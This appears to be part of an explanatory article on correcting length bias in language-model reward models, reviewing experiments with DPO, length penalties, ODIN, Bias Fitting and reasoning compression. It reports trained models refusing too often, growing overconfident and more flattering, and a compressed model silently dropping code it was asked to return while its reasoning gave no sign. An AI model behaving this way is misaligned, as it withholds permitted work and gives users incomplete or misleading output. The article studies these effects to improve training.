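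The researchers turned 3,200 preference pairs into 5,954 new ones and trained models on both sets with DPO. Llama 2 70B exceeded the length limit on 7.1% of test prompts after this training, compared with 65.8% after ordinary DPO and 45.0% after DPO with a length term. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original length, the ordinary DPO model exceeded nearly all of them, while their model exceeded fewer than 10%. A length term makes answers shorter in general but doesn't train a model to produce answers of a particular length.

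This training lets the user override a length preference but doesn't remove it from the reward. It covered only maximum lengths, so it wouldn't help someone whose assistant writes too little. To help them, the data would also need minimum lengths, with pairs in which the shorter answer loses because it is under the minimum.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* introduced a "verbosity" setting that also lets developers choose a level of detail: low, medium or high. Medium is the default, but in its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI says low is often the better starting point for concise answers. On a help page, OpenAI explains that the setting affects the level of detail but doesn't impose a hard limit. Developers who need a minimum length have to ask for it in the prompt, because there is no setting for it. A higher verbosity setting asks for more detail, which is not the same as asking for a complete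 translation.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes GPT-6 Astra as tending towards detailed, formatted answers. It suggests text that developers can add to their prompts, including a request for clear, concise paragraphs and a ban on closing summaries. Another instruction tells the model not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens". Written instructions can discourage both padding and unfinished work, whereas a length penalty lowers the reward for a needless recap and for necessary text, such as the last page of a contract, at the same rate.

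## What length corrections damage

Correcting a reward model for favouring long answers can make it worse at recognising when the longer answer is better. An assistant trained with the corrected model may write less than it did before preference training. Some corrections control length but damage factual accuracy or another quality that developers may not be measuring.

### Pairs in which raters chose the longer answer

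Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, retested length balancing and ODIN, which gives length its own score and then discards that score. They trained reward models on WebGPT's comparisons and counted how often each disagreed with the raters.

| Reward model | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer | Correlation between score and length |
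|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Balanced | 44% | 37% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 45% | 39% | −0.07 |

Both corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs length-sensitive and argue that some questions, such as "Explain to me like I'm five", need detail. But they sorted the pairs by the rater's choice, not by the question, so a pair counts as length-sensitive even if the rater chose the longer answer because the shorter one contained a mistake.

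Some increase in errors was also inevitable. A rule that always picks the longer answer makes no errors on these pairs, so the ordinary reward model's 19% partly reflects its length bias. More worryingly, the corrections overshot, and the corrected models favoured longer answers less often than the raters did. If raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, as Singhal and colleagues found for WebGPT, these error rates imply that the ordinary reward model favoured it in about 73% of pairs and the corrected ones in about 48%.

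The policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 125 tokens per answer, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning and 261 with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the ordinary policy's answers 45% of the time and the shorter ones 25%, and the rest were ties. On length-sensitive questions the gap widened to 56% against 20%. GPT-4o's preference on length could explain part of this gap. Shorter answers don't always lose, as Singhal's balanced policy for Stack showed.

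### How a correction can move the fault

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a developer removes length from the reward, training may push the policy harder towards something else that the reward model scores highly. The argument requires that reward models respond to several related surface features, such as length and a confident tone, and that each feature carries some real information about quality, which is why the reward model learns it. It also requires that developers check the correction on answers that differ from those the policy goes on to write.

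In an invented example, a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence. The earlier formula for a normal curve extends to two features. With β at 1, training shifts each feature by its own effect on the score, plus the other feature's effect multiplied by the correlation between the two features. The table shows these shifts in standard deviations.

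| Starting model's answers | Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers hedge more (correlation −0.5) | Original | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Longer answers hedge more (correlation −0.5) | Length removed | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Length and confidence unrelated | Original | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Length and confidence unrelated | Length removed | 0 | +1.0 |

The length correction works as intended when length and hedging are unrelated, but when longer answers hedge more, it makes answers shorter than before training and doubles the rise in confidence. A developer who tests the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers gets the same result in both cases, because the difference is in the starting model.

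The paper proves a general version of this. It constructs four starting models for which the reward model, the correction and the test data are identical but the outcomes differ. One policy simply improves, a second improves but also shifts towards an unwanted feature, a third shifts without improving, and the fourth gets worse without shifting. No test on the fixed data can distinguish these cases, even if each answer's quality is known perfectly.

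Developers can distinguish the outcomes by training policies with and without the correction, then comparing the quality and other features of their answers. This comparison can rule out shifts only in the features they measure. The proof shows only that such cases are possible, not how common they are. In a survey of 30 published works on correcting reward biases, the researchers found none that reported all the necessary evidence. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own retests.

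### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of three values of λ. On TriviaQA, the model had to give a short factual answer and a probability that it was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
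|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth and cut TriviaQA accuracy by 15 percentage points, while the model became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked without doing harm.

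*Reward Bias Substitution* links the result to hedging. Reward models already score expressions of doubt lower, and a length penalty adds to the pressure to sound certain because expressing doubt takes extra words. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

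This explains the rise in confidence better than the much larger loss of accuracy, since leaving out "I'm not sure" shouldn't make a model less accurate. The researchers didn't directly test whether the policy was earning more reward through confidence, so the penalty may have damaged its written answers in some other way that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment covered only one small policy and one reward model.

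A length penalty might also encourage flattery. The researchers analysed eight models' replies to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies endorsing the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it.

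Refusing is an even easier way for a model to shorten its answers. When Miao and colleagues (2025) retested Singhal's length penalty, the policy refused too often late in training. They gave examples but didn't compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised policy. Wang and colleagues (2026) gave less weight to certain training pairs, including some that favoured a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. Their reward model's accuracy then fell by 44 points on easy tests of whether it preferred answering harmless requests to refusing them.

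Length corrections may also harm summarisation, where answers are already short. In one setting, adding a length term to DPO lowered the win rate of Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45%, as judged by GPT-4. The original researchers described the drop as not statistically significant, but *Reward Bias Substitution* estimates that it was significant.

### A correction that created a preference for short answers

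The same researchers also found an unexpected effect when they retested locally weighted regression, which subtracts the average score for each length. They had Llama 3.2 1B write 64 answers to each prompt and used five reward models to pick the best. The table shows the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | Maths problems, before | Maths problems, after |
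|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, three reward models that had favoured longer answers now favoured shorter ones, and AllenAI's slight preference for short answers grew. On maths problems, the four newer reward models favoured longer solutions more than before.

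This probably happens because the regression combines answers to different prompts. If some prompts tend to get long answers that score well, the regression will overestimate the effect of length among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting that estimate then gives short answers an advantage. In maths, hard problems may produce long solutions with low scores, which would have the opposite effect.

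The resulting changes in quality were mostly small. On AlpacaEval, the answers picked after the correction won between 48% and 51% of comparisons with those picked before it. In maths, the share of correct solutions picked by AllenAI's reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the shares for the other reward models changed by less than a point.

Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation, did better in this test. It improved the chosen answers on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. With the fifth, AllenAI's, the corrected choices won only 46% of the time. The two papers share three authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

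### Penalties on reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers have a separate motive for shortening this reasoning, since every token costs money to generate. A penalty on reasoning alone would not count the length of the final answer, whereas the λ penalty above applied directly to the text a user reads.

Two researchers looked for side effects of a combined penalty in a short project in 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on 2,400 maths problems, counting the tokens in both the reasoning and the answer. A wrong solution earned nothing, and a correct one earned:

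reward = 1 − α × sigmoid(z)

Here z is how many standard deviations longer the solution is than the average correct solution to the same problem. With α at 0.4, a correct solution of average length earns 0.8 and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. No correct solution can earn less than 0.6, so the model never gains by replacing a long correct answer with a short wrong one.

The strongest compression cut Qwen's output to about 15% of its original length. In a check with α at 0.4, accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition stayed about the same, although the researchers allowed only one attempt per problem.

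They also measured whether the stated reasoning was faithful, meaning that it disclosed what led to the answer. They added hints to 5,000 multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. The reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint more often as the penalty grew stronger. Shorter reasoning explained only part of this increase, since about 59% of it remained at the strongest penalty after they allowed for length. An earlier team had reported that faithfulness fell, but it looked for any mention of the hint, even in reasoning that went on to set the hint aside.

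The penalised model took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a text of 2,500 tokens, Qwen was right 94% of the time before training and 84% afterwards. In half of its failures, it checked whole paragraphs instead of single words. Telling it to work step by step restored the more careful method.

A coding test produced the closest match to an assistant that shortens text it should return in full. The task was to move one function out of a class and return the complete program. In two tasks, the most heavily compressed model made the requested change but often left out everything after the place where the function had been. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function also needed a change, performance recovered fully. The model had been dropping text that it only needed to copy, and its reasoning gave no sign of this.

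No rater took part in this training, so the omissions are evidence that a length penalty alone can cause incomplete answers. The penalty covered the reasoning and the answer together, so the experiment can't show whether shortening only the reasoning would have the same effect. Training another copy with a penalty only on reasoning tokens would test this.

Other behaviour changed less. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, three penalised models refused bluntly more often and explained their refusals less often, but their overall refusal rate barely changed. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, an AI judge found no clear change in false claims, confusion, tone or the amount of information. That comparison used a less compressed model than the coding test, and few chat prompts ask a model to copy a long text in full.

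### Should the correlation be zero?

Most of these corrections are meant to make the reward unrelated to length. Even Zhao and colleagues, who developed Bias Fitting, question this goal, partly because users sometimes ask for long answers.

Zhao and colleagues defend their own results against the charge of overcorrection. With Qwen2.5-7B, Bias Fitting lowered the reward model's accuracy from 81% to 74% where raters had chosen the longer answer and raised it from 57% to 66% where they had chosen the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues interpret the fall as the loss of a shortcut, since a reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would be 100% accurate on the first group. Bu and colleagues treat a similar but larger fall as a failure to recognise when people want detail. The percentages fit both interpretations because they don't show why raters chose the longer answer.

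The landlord's notice shows why zero correlation between score and length can be the wrong target, even for a reward model that ignores length. Suppose the model gives the clean 34-word translation a score of 1, the 46-word reply with pleasantries 0.5 and the 19-word summary −1. The correlation is 0.76, only because the summary is short and incomplete. To reach zero without changing the other two scores, a developer would have to lower the padded reply's score to about −1.15, below the summary's. Without the summary, the correlation would be negative, so the right value depends on which answers are in the sample.

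Fein and colleagues set a narrower target: length alone shouldn't make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one. This works well for maths problems. For a translation, a developer would also have to count missing text as an error, because every sentence in an incomplete translation may be accurate.

Bu and colleagues propose letting the prompt decide. Their reward model has separate scores for quality and length, as ODIN does, but it keeps the length score and learns how much weight each prompt should give it:

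reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

On WebGPT, this adaptive model was wrong on 30% of the pairs where raters chose the longer answer and 47% of those where they chose the shorter one. Its overall accuracy was 63%, slightly above the ordinary reward model's 62%. By the same estimate as before, it favoured the longer answer in about 59% of pairs, much closer to the raters' 56% than the other models were. In tests on another dataset, the way its reliance on length varied between four Reddit forums was also closer to the pattern in people's votes.

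The policy trained with the adaptive reward model wrote 228 tokens on average, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the ordinary policy's by 37% to 28%. This lead could be chance, because the percentages for each group of questions are all multiples of two, which suggests only about 50 questions per group. In four further tests with other datasets or base models, the adaptive reward model was always more accurate than balancing or ODIN, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only one.

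A prompt-dependent weight could help with full-length documents if the model learned that a request to translate a contract calls for a long answer. Nobody seems to have tested this. The weight would also apply to all the text in the answer, so it would reward an unnecessary introduction as well as a page that might otherwise be left out.
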